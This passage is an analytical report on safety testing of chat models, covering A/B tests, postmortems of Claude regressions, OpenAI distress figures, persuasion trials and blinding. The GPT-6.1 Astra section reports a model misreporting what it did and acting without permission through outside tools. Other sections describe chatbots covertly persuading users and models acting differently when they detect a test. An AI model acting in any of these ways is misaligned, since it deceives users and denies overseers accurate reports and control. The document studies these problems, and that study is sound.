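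Even if a company uses engagement only to choose among versions that have passed a safety test, it will detect gains in engagement more reliably than increases in rare harms, because every user either comes back or doesn't, while very few come to harm. With 50,000 users in each arm, a company would detect a rise in daily return from 50 to 51 percent almost nine times out of ten, but it would usually miss a 20 percent rise in a rare harm. The people who decide on the release will therefore usually see a clear gain and no clear sign of harm, even when the new version is more dangerous.

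## Safety and quality regressions found without a randomized comparison

Companies find many regressions without an A/B test, through complaints, internal tests, or comparisons of figures from before and after a change. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of several such cases. In most of them, a randomized comparison would have revealed the cause sooner or measured the effect better.

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

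In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when a routing bug started sending 0.8 percent of ordinary requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and they gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spreads work among its servers sharply increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message.

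The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

The 30 percent figure measures how many people the routing bug reached, but not how badly it affected each one. Routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each and the router misdirects 0.8 percent of them, or 400 messages. If it picks messages independently, about 330 users get one or two bad replies. If it is perfectly sticky, 8 users get all 50 of their replies from the wrong servers. The share of bad replies is 0.8 percent in both cases, so a company that tracks only that share would miss the difference between one bad reply and fifty in a row, which matters a lot for someone in distress.

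The bug amounted to an accidental experiment. Two versions of Sonnet 4, counting settings and software as part of a version, ran at the same time, and users did not choose between them. Sticky routing kept many users on one version, much as consistent bucketing does. But nobody had planned the split or logged it as an experiment. Anthropic later worked out the percentages, so some record of the routing must have existed, but its account does not mention comparing the two groups' outcomes while the fault lasted.

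Such a comparison could have been quick. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 2 percent of normal replies and 4 percent of replies from the wrong servers. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 2 to 2.016 percent, too small a change to notice. Even in the worst hour it reaches only 2.32 percent. Detecting the difference by comparing the two groups directly would take about 1,140 replies from each group, with each reply from a different user. The analyst would have to compare requests from the same hours and the same platform, because the misrouted share varied with both. It peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

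An ordinary A/B test of a new model would have missed the bug, because requests from both arms would have passed through the same faulty router. To find faults like this, a company must also randomize changes to its infrastructure, such as the one on 29 August. Anthropic did test deployments on small "canary" groups first, but such tests detect only the problems a company measures, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

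The word-dropping bug was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution. Undoing it on a random half of the servers first would have shown whether Sonnet 4 had the bug, but it would also have left users on the other half with a possible fault for longer. That might be acceptable for a fault in quality. For a suspected danger to users, restoring the old software everywhere is better, even if the company never learns the cause.

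Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its live systems and better debugging tools. A programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the company was just relying more on evaluations. Running them on live systems helps, but a small run can miss a rare fault. If each request independently has a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, a set of 100 test prompts has a 45 percent chance of never reaching a wrong server.

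### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second run of complaints came from the three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt line that demanded short answers. They overlapped like this:

| Period | Lower effort | Memory bug | Prompt line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
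| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

Comparing February with early April would therefore mix the effects of two changes. Anthropic also released the prompt line on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so people who switched to that model got both at once. If Anthropic had tested each change on a random sample of users, with a separate seed for each test, it could have told the effects apart even while the changes overlapped.

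At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems users reported, for reasons that differed from one change to the next.

Anthropic had found in internal tests that lower effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision after about five weeks. Before the reversal, it had added several reminders that people could choose a higher setting, but most stayed on medium. A company that looked only at which setting people used might have concluded that they were happy with it.

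The memory bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was an internal-only test of message queuing. The other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

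A live comparison would have covered a wider range of setups than the staff used, but it could still have missed this bug, which affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. If 5 percent of sessions sit idle that long, averaging over all sessions shrinks the measured effect to a twentieth of its size in the affected ones. Analysts can avoid this dilution by comparing only what happens after a session's first idle hour, which is fair because the two versions behave identically until then.

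The prompt line passed several weeks of internal testing with no regression in the chosen evaluations. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set while removing lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation). One evaluation then showed the 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because everything else stayed the same, this is the most controlled comparison in Anthropic's account. But Anthropic published no margin of error, and a search through many evaluations will often turn up a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop.

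Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. For any change that might make the model less intelligent, it promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before the company extends it. These would limit how many people a bad change reaches, but engineers may not recognise which changes carry that risk. They intended the memory change only to save time and cost, so they might have exempted it.

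Both episodes were quality regressions, and neither postmortem reports that Claude's answers became more dangerous. But a similar memory bug could affect safety, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning could also lose its conclusion that a user is at risk.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month it announced that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. Those figures describe live use, and the company published them alongside two other kinds of evidence:

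| Subject | Undesired replies in live use, against the August version | Compliant replies on fixed test sets, August and October versions | Undesired replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 27% and 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 77% and 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 50% and 97% | 42% fewer |

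The clinicians rated between 507 and 677 replies on each subject, all from difficult conversations. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the model in the other columns, so their percentages can't be used to check the exact size of the live figures.

Both versions faced the same conversations on the fixed test sets, so a change in users cannot explain the improvement, but the choice of conversations might explain part of it. OpenAI built the sets for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two versions each mishandle 10 percent of situations, and their failures are independent. On a test made up entirely of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0 percent and the new one 90 percent, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's sets were not that extreme, but they were better suited to finding old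 weaknesses than new ones.

The update also did slightly worse on some other tests. Its score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and its rate of made-up answers on about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49 to 52 percent. With that many questions, the rise in made-up answers is probably not due to chance alone.

The live figures are closer to what people experienced, but several other things changed at about the same time. In late September, OpenAI began testing a router that could switch individual messages in sensitive conversations to another model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router later sent such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the model that had just received the update (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the fall in the self-harm figure to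 "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, so that figure does not measure the model's effect alone.

Routing can change a model's rate of bad replies even when the model stays the same. Suppose 40 percent of its sensitive conversations are hard, with bad replies 20 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent are easier, with bad replies 5 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 11 percent. If a router then sends half of the hard conversations elsewhere, the rate falls to 8.75 percent, an apparent improvement of about 20 percent. Routing more hard conversations to the model would raise the rate and hide part of a real improvement.

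The measurement may also have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. One safeguard is to grade old and new conversations together with the same grader. The company does not say how it produced the live comparison, whether the two versions were in use at the same time, or how wide the margins of error are.

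Clinicians' assessments, test results and live estimates all show large improvements, so the update probably made ChatGPT safer for people in distress, though how much safer is uncertain.

A randomized comparison could have settled that with few people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the old version gives a bad reply in 10 percent of these conversations and the new one in 3.5 percent, a fall of 65 percent. Detecting the difference would take about 230 such conversations in each arm. That is a week of data from about 153,000 users per arm, if the company can identify every such conversation. Both arms would have the same router and hotlines, so these could not create a false difference between the versions.

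This test raises its own ethical problem, because OpenAI already expected the new version to be safer. In the example, about 15 people at risk of suicide would get a bad reply because the company had kept them on the old version. A randomized rollout over a week or so avoids most of this problem if the company needs that time anyway for technical reasons. Keeping people on the old version only to get a more precise estimate would be harder to defend.

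### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

In September 2026, OpenAI found a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the model, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

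A live A/B test would have added little to this decision. It could have shown how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but users have difficulty noticing it. Someone whose coding agent falsely reports that it ran the tests will be satisfied until something breaks, and may press thumbs-up before then. Internal testers can compare the model's report with a record of what it did. An agent that oversteps its instructions can also harm people outside the experiment, for example by sending a message or changing a shared file. Those people have not even agreed to the product's terms.

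OpenAI had responded differently to an offline warning a month earlier, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. The two decisions may be consistent if the regression in GPT-6.1 was larger or more dangerous. Outsiders cannot check this because the public descriptions of GPT-6.1 give no rates for either model.

Staff who try a new model are exposed to it too. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Jain said development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

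### What user complaints detect

User complaints revealed both of Anthropic's episodes, which its evaluations had missed. Users try far more tasks and setups than any test team, and programmers can usually tell when code has stopped working. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said it could find and fix the problems because people had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. In *Model output quality* (2025), posted on its status page, Anthropic also thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the server bugs.

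User complaints are slow to reveal a fault that affects few people. The routing bug had been active for about three weeks before frequent, persistent reports led Anthropic to investigate. Complaints are also a poor measure of how widespread a fault is. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, argued that the 2025 bugs were much less common than online complaints had made them seem. Once people hear that a model has got worse, they may blame the new fault for errors the model has always made.

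User complaints rarely identify the cause of a regression. When negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine server change. It had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

Recording the arm, software version and server type with each complaint would help with this. Suppose 300 different users complain in a day and 0.8 percent of requests go to a certain group of servers. If those servers are no worse than the others, two or three of the complaints should come from them. Eight or more would happen by chance on only about 3 days in 1,000. In a randomized test, complaints can be compared fairly between arms because publicity reaches both equally.

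Even a fair count of complaints measures what annoys people, which can differ from what harms them. Turley commented on the new routing system in response to "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users, so a change designed to protect people in distress had produced complaints. A company that relied on complaints would have recorded the change as a regression.

The opposite error, in which users don't report a real regression, is more dangerous. Users did complain about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but only after the sycophantic version had reached everyone. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. This protects users but makes the company more dependent on reports from people who know that something has gone wrong. A person in a manic episode may think the model is working better than ever because it agrees with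 every grand plan, and so may not report a problem.

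## Trials with consenting participants, and what blinding requires

A company can learn how users fare, including those who would never complain, by recruiting people for a study, telling them about it and asking them how they are doing. It can still assign them to versions at random and keep the assignment secret. Two trials, in 2025 and 2026, followed people for weeks in this way. The 2026 trial hid much more from its participants than a drug trial would.

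### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of how ChatGPT affects loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) give an ethical reason for recruiting participants instead of experimenting on the live service. They believe users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being, particularly one that looks for psychological harm. They also had practical reasons: OpenAI knew little about its users' circumstances, few users fill in surveys, and the company couldn't dictate how people used the live product.

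Eight months later, OpenAI published A/B test results on emotional reliance for GPT-5.1. If the users in those tests had not opted in, the company departed from its own researchers' principle, unless it does not consider a release test an experiment on well-being.

The researchers recruited people through an online panel and paid them $100 for finishing. Each participant got a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly set each account to text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a neutral, professional one. They also randomly assigned each participant to get a personal topic each day (such as a treasured memory), a practical topic each day (such as budgeting), or no topic, which made nine groups. The two voice personalities ran on the same model with different system prompts, so comparing them meant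 comparing two model versions.

An institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, approved the trial. Participants gave explicit informed consent to the analysis of their individual data, and the weekly questionnaires about their feelings must have given them a good idea of what was being studied. They were less likely to guess which personality they had been given, because nobody had both to compare and nearly 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. In their outline of the procedure, Phang and colleagues end with a final questionnaire and do not mention a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what they had held back.

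OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Voice was associated with better well-being when used briefly and with worse outcomes when used for long periods each day. Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but socialized less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

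The trial gives only limited reassurance about the engaging voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 981 people who finished, out of 2,539 recruited. If people upset by the engaging voice were more likely to drop out, a comparison of those who finished would miss them. With about 330 finishers for each setting, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). It could easily have missed a smaller effect, and a harm to 0.07 percent of users would, on average, have affected fewer than one participant.

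Some of the published comparisons also hold the amount of use constant, which can hide harm. Suppose a warm version is no more harmful per hour than another version, but its users talk to it for two more hours a week, and each hour adds one point to their dependence score. Its users end up two points worse off, yet an analysis that holds hours constant would show no difference. This could matter here, because the group with the engaging voice and no set topic had the most people in the heaviest tenth of users.

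Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. Phang and colleagues expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, since people usually choose that use themselves. The trial may therefore provide little evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version designed to do something its users would probably object to. They built their own chat service and invited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three arms:

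- A "stealth" arm of 1,422 people, whose chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- A control arm of 1,106 people with the unmodified chatbot.
- A "single-shot" arm of 632 people, who had the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

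Participants gave informed consent at the start. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, how to set up the service, and that they might encounter persuasive information. The disclosures they list do not mention the topic or the hidden instruction. Two university review boards judged the study exempt from full review.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Measured as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

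One reason for the small effect is that the hidden instruction seldom affected the conversation. Only 60 percent of the stealth arm ever had a conversation that mentioned UBI, and 44 percent had one in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people who got such an argument. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark about UBI in a chat about something else, such as rent, is not very persuasive.

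The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth arm to encounter the subject. After five weeks only a third had, so they added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service. They did this in every arm, so the comparison stayed fair, but its results now applied to a service that nudges users towards talking about money.

The most useful result for safety testing is that participants in the stealth arm were slightly more likely than those in the control arm to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them (about 0.13 standard deviations on each question). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control arm did and sent about as many messages. A product test that tracked only trust and usage would have missed the problem with a version built to manipulate people. Payment may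 have raised usage, since participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

The same people had already been in another hidden experiment. For nine days in July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 participants a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The overall effect had nearly vanished by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions. For most of that time, belief that scientists consider social media harmful stayed about 0.1 standard deviations lower among people who had used the one-sided chatbot.

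The instructions did tell the chatbot to drop the advocacy and point participants to help if they showed any sign of distress. But Velez and colleagues describe no debriefing after either experiment. They had a practical reason to say nothing in August, because participants who learned about one hidden instruction would have looked out for another, though that reason no longer applied once the last survey closed.

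Debriefing can repair some of the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise or lower belief in the theory, and later corrections reversed the increases. Participants who drop out may miss the correction, so researchers need to send it to them as well.

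### Comparing models in shorter experiments

Researchers can also use recruited participants to compare models directly on a harmful ability, such as political persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Velez and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 people before launching their service. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion on universal basic income by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56, relative to a conversation on another subject.

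Such experiments are quick, and their effects are large enough to measure with a few hundred people per arm. They cannot measure the effect in ordinary use, where the same ability had about a tenth as much effect over eight weeks. A company could reasonably use them to test whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one, then use live traffic to measure how often its responses attempt to persuade users.

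Costello and colleagues' experiments also show why participants' approval is a poor test of safety, even when participants don't know which version they have. People who talked with the model that promoted a conspiracy theory rated it more informative and collaborative than other participants rated the model that argued against one. They also reported greater trust in AI.

Trials of companion chatbots deal with harms that develop more slowly, and they have often been small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people to see how such chatbots affect their social lives. A trial of that size can detect only fairly large average effects.

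### Blinding users

Users who know which version they are using may judge it by its reputation or use it differently, for instance by sharing more about themselves with an older model they trust.

In August 2025, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and some users protested, several people set up blind comparisons of the two models. One came from a data vendor, which sells human judgements to AI developers and so has an interest in showing their value. Its 490 evaluators judged 850 conversations. If each conversation gave one vote, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points either way, or slightly more because some evaluators must have judged more than one conversation.

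Hiding the names keeps GPT-4o's reputation from influencing the vote, but measuring how much the name matters requires a second group of evaluators, chosen at random from the same people, who see the names. If GPT-4o won 60 percent of votes with its name showing and 48 percent without, the name would have added 12 percentage points. With 850 votes in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be just under 5 points.

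Blind evaluators also lack the history that the protesting users had with GPT-4o. Someone who had talked to it every night for months lost a familiar companion with a memory of their conversations. An evaluator who meets both models for a few minutes can't judge that loss, so a win for GPT-5 in a blind test would not have shown that the protesters imagined it.

Research on labels gives no simple rule for how much a name affects people's responses. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people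 were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. The studies measured different things, and their labels distinguished AI from humans rather than one model from another, so a company that wants to know how its own product names affect users will have to test them.

### Blinding graders and analysts

People who grade answers for safety can unintentionally favour one version. For example, a grader who has heard that the new model is safer may judge its borderline answers more leniently. Removing the label helps only if graders can't identify the version from the text, and they often can, since one model may use more headings and lists while another opens with praise.

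The company can strip out the formatting and mix both versions' replies in random order. It should be wary of also rewriting the replies in a uniform style, because that would remove the evidence if the suspected harm is a gushing tone. Asking a narrow question, such as "Does this reply tell the user to stop taking their medicine?", also leaves less room for favouritism than asking "Which reply is better?"

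Analysts need blinding because they choose what to count. They can work with arms labeled X and Y, and learn which arm had the new version only after they have fixed the definition of harm, the exclusions and the dates. Meanwhile, a separate monitor who knows the assignment can watch for danger.

Velez and colleagues used the more common safeguard of publicly registering their plan, which they did a day after the hidden persuasion began and before they had any outcome data. They list six departures from the plan, and none of the companies' accounts of live tests is as open. Most of the departures are minor, and one made the statistics stricter. But they ran one check after seeing preliminary results, although the plan required it before they exported any outcomes. They also cancelled a second survey, due four weeks after the first, because the first effect was so small. That would be a bad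 reason in a safety trial, since some harms take time to appear.

Registration also determined how to interpret the main result. The 95 percent interval for the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the result would be borderline under an ordinary two-sided test. It counts as significant because the researchers had committed in advance to a one-sided test. The result would deserve much less confidence if they had chosen that test after seeing the data.

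### Blinding the model

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently, so the model needs blinding too. The hidden instruction in the July experiment on social media began with "STUDY CONDITION", so the model had every reason to infer that it was taking part in research. That probably did little harm in a test of whether a prompt could shift opinions, but the same heading could invalidate a test of whether a model behaves safely when left to itself.

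Live A/B tests largely avoid the problem because their traffic is ordinary use, so messages need not reveal that an experiment is running. Recruited participants are more likely to reveal the experiment to the model. They may write that they have to chat for five minutes to get paid, or open with a topic that sounds assigned. Researchers can search the conversations for such remarks, compare how often they occur in each arm, and check whether the model behaves differently after them.

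GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm in offline tests than in live use. A model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would do better offline, so that behavior doesn't explain every gap between offline and live results.

### How blinding breaks, and how to measure it

Blinding is hard to maintain in chat products. A long-time user may notice within a few messages that the replies have become shorter or warmer. Users can also compare replies with each other. Velez and colleagues' participants were spread across three states and had little chance of meeting, but ChatGPT users post thousands of screenshots, and two people who ask the same question can soon work out that they have different versions.

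The model can also break the blinding if a user asks about its instructions. In simulated conversations before the trial, DeepSeek V3.2 kept its instructions confidential when asked, but a safety trial should not rely on that. If the new version has to mislead users about itself, the trial changes its honesty, which may be one of the things being tested. It is better to keep the name of the arm out of the model's input, so that there is nothing in its instructions to reveal. The model may still have learned its own name in training, in which case a truthful "I can't tell you which version this is" is better than a false answer.

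The usual way to measure the damage is to ask participants which version they think they have, with "don't know" as an option. Suppose 1,000 people in each arm answer:

| | Guess "new" | Guess "old" | Don't know | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the new version | 400 | 250 | 350 | +15 percent |
| Given the old version | 380 | 260 | 360 | −12 percent |

The first row looks like a failure of blinding, because correct guesses clearly outnumber wrong ones. The second row shows otherwise. People in both arms lean towards thinking that they have the new version, and they do so almost equally. What biases a comparison is the gap in belief between the arms:

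false difference = (share of the new arm guessing "new" − share of the old arm guessing "new") × effect of the belief

If participants' well-being scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations when they believe they have the new version, the 2-percentage-point gap between the arms in the share who guessed "new" creates a false difference of only 0.004. If just 20 percent of the old arm had guessed "new", the gap would be 20 points and the false difference 0.04, which is larger than the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in Velez and colleagues' trial. If everyone were told which version they had, the false difference would be 0.2.

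By the end of a trial, people who feel better may take that as a sign that they had the new version, so a real benefit can look like broken blinding. Asking participants in the first week which version they think they have, and why, helps to tell the two apart. "It uses fewer lists" suggests that they recognized the version by its style, while "I've been sleeping better" suggests that they are guessing from its effect.

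Graders can take the same test. If a grader identifies the version behind 116 of 200 replies, or 58 percent, luck is an unlikely explanation. The company could then check whether the safety result holds among the replies whose version the grader could not identify.

### Consent without revealing the arm

In a typical drug trial, patients learn the known risks of the drug and the placebo, and that chance will decide which one they get. They don't learn which one they got, but they have still given informed consent because they accepted both possibilities. A doctor can find out the assignment in an emergency.

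The same approach would work for a chat model. A company could tell volunteers that for the next two months they will use either the current version or a new one, that the study is checking whether the new one gives worse advice to people in distress, and that they can leave at any time. It could promise to tell them at the end which version they had. The company can explain all this without revealing who has which version during the study, so informed consent is compatible with blinding.

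Velez and colleagues concealed more than which arm participants were in. Beyond a mention of persuasive information, participants did not know what kind of treatment they might get. Patients in an equivalent drug trial would know only that some of the pills might affect them. This was hard to avoid, because warning participants that the chatbot might secretly argue against their views on UBI would have defeated the purpose. Tests for flattery or manipulation have the same problem, because the harm depends on people not expecting it. The problem hardly arises in tests for dangerous medical advice or made-up facts, where participants can know exactly what the researchers are looking for and still have trouble spotting it.

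Even a well-worded announcement can make a trial less sensitive, because people may behave differently once they know about the study. Suppose 2 percent of users normally tell the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it answers 5 percent of them badly under version A and 10 percent under version B. That makes 10 bad answers per 10,000 users under A and 20 under B. If half of the users who would have mentioned suicidal thoughts keep quiet because researchers may read what they write, the figures fall to 5 and 10. B's rate is still twice A's, so the trial can still show that B is worse, but it needs twice as many users in each arm.

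The announcement is more misleading when it changes how people respond to the harm. Participants who expect persuasion may resist it, which would shrink the difference between the versions. Velez and colleagues give this as one reason their trial may understate what a determined company could achieve.

An announcement also affects who takes part. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters by email and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the others may never have opened the email. Those who joined were more politically engaged than voters in general, and such differences between volunteers and the wider population can distort a result. Both trials excluded minors.

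A company that runs its own trial can estimate how much the announcement changed participants' behavior, because its ordinary users and the control arm both use version A. If 2 percent of ordinary users mention suicidal thoughts but 1 percent of the control arm do, either the announcement made people less willing to mention them or the volunteers already differed from other users. The company can check which by looking at the volunteers' earlier conversations, if they agree to this. If their mentions began to drop on the day of the announcement and other users' did not, the announcement is the likely cause.

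### A short product test and a safety trial

Telling people about a study distorts the results of a short product test more than those of a long safety trial. Most of GitHub's Copilot tests ran for at least a week, and participants who had just heard about a study might spend much of a week trying the model out. A longer trial gives that curiosity time to fade. Velez and colleagues let people use their service for four weeks before assigning anyone to an arm, and trust in it rose slightly over that time. A company could announce a trial, leave every volunteer on version A for a month, and then move half of them to B without saying who.

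| | Short product test | Safety trial with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A random share of all users | Volunteers who know about the study |
| Usual length | One or two weeks | One month or more |
| Outcomes | Ratings, usage, graded replies | Well-being and beliefs, with follow-up |
| Suited to | Faults visible in single replies | Harm that builds up or shows outside the app |
| Main blind spot | What happens to people afterwards | People who would not volunteer |

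The two kinds of test also need secrecy for different reasons. A product test mostly compares reactions, such as ratings and return visits, which a product's name can easily sway. Hiding the version therefore helps a lot, but hiding the whole experiment helps less, as long as both arms get the same notice. A safety trial can use some outcomes that a name hardly affects, such as whether a participant went to hospital. For those outcomes, researchers could even tell participants which arm they are in with little damage to the measurement, although knowing the version might still change how participants use it.

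## How people react to being tested without being told

Most people in a live test of a chat model never learn about it. Researchers have tried to study what people think of such tests, usually by asking them to judge hypothetical ones. A few real experiments have also become public and caused an uproar.

### The finding that people object to experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 online studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read a short story about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, 413 participants each read one of three versions of a story about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow standard precautions against deadly catheter infections. In one version, the director has the precautions printed on doctors' ID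 badges, and the average rating was 3.93. In another, the director puts up posters in treatment rooms, and the average was 4.35. In the third, the director runs an experiment that randomly assigns each patient to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, and the average was 2.74.

Every patient in that experiment gets something that most participants approved of. None of the stories mentioned consent, whether the director ran an experiment or gave everyone the same thing. Yet when the researchers sorted participants' comments in four of the studies, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about an untested policy. About 24 percent of the first group objected to treating people as "guinea pigs" or to experimenting in general, compared with one of the 791 people in the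 second.

Meyer and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that people might dislike leaving treatment to chance. To test this, they set one story in a walk-in clinic where patients see whichever doctor is free and each doctor always prescribes the same drug, so chance decides the drug with or without an experiment. The gap between the ratings shrank by about 30 percent but was still large. In a repeat with another online panel, the gap was small and of borderline significance.

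Ratings barely changed when a story included the director's plan to later give everyone whichever method saved more lives, which suggests that suspicion of bad motives doesn't explain much of the reaction. A chat company may therefore not win users over by explaining the purpose of a test. Education and scientific knowledge also made almost no difference, and health professionals reacted much as the public did.

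### The case that people object only to bad policies

*Critical Condition* (2019), by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, reaches the opposite conclusion, based on six studies of decisions by companies. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than they rejected the policy alone.

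In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by the Spanish business school Esade, Simonsohn says people accept an employer's test of a €5 payment for going to the gym but reject a test of a fine for not going. They reject the second test because they hate the fine. Simonsohn thinks an experiment makes a bad policy slightly more acceptable, since somebody might at least learn something from it.

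The two teams disagree partly about what average ratings show. Suppose half of all participants rate policy A at 5 and policy B at 3, while the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3, a point below either policy, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this could explain much of what Meyer and colleagues found, since each participant in Meyer's studies rated only policy A, policy B or the experiment.

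The published percentages show how far the argument can go. These are the shares of participants who objected in seven of the scenarios, with a column added for the two policies together:
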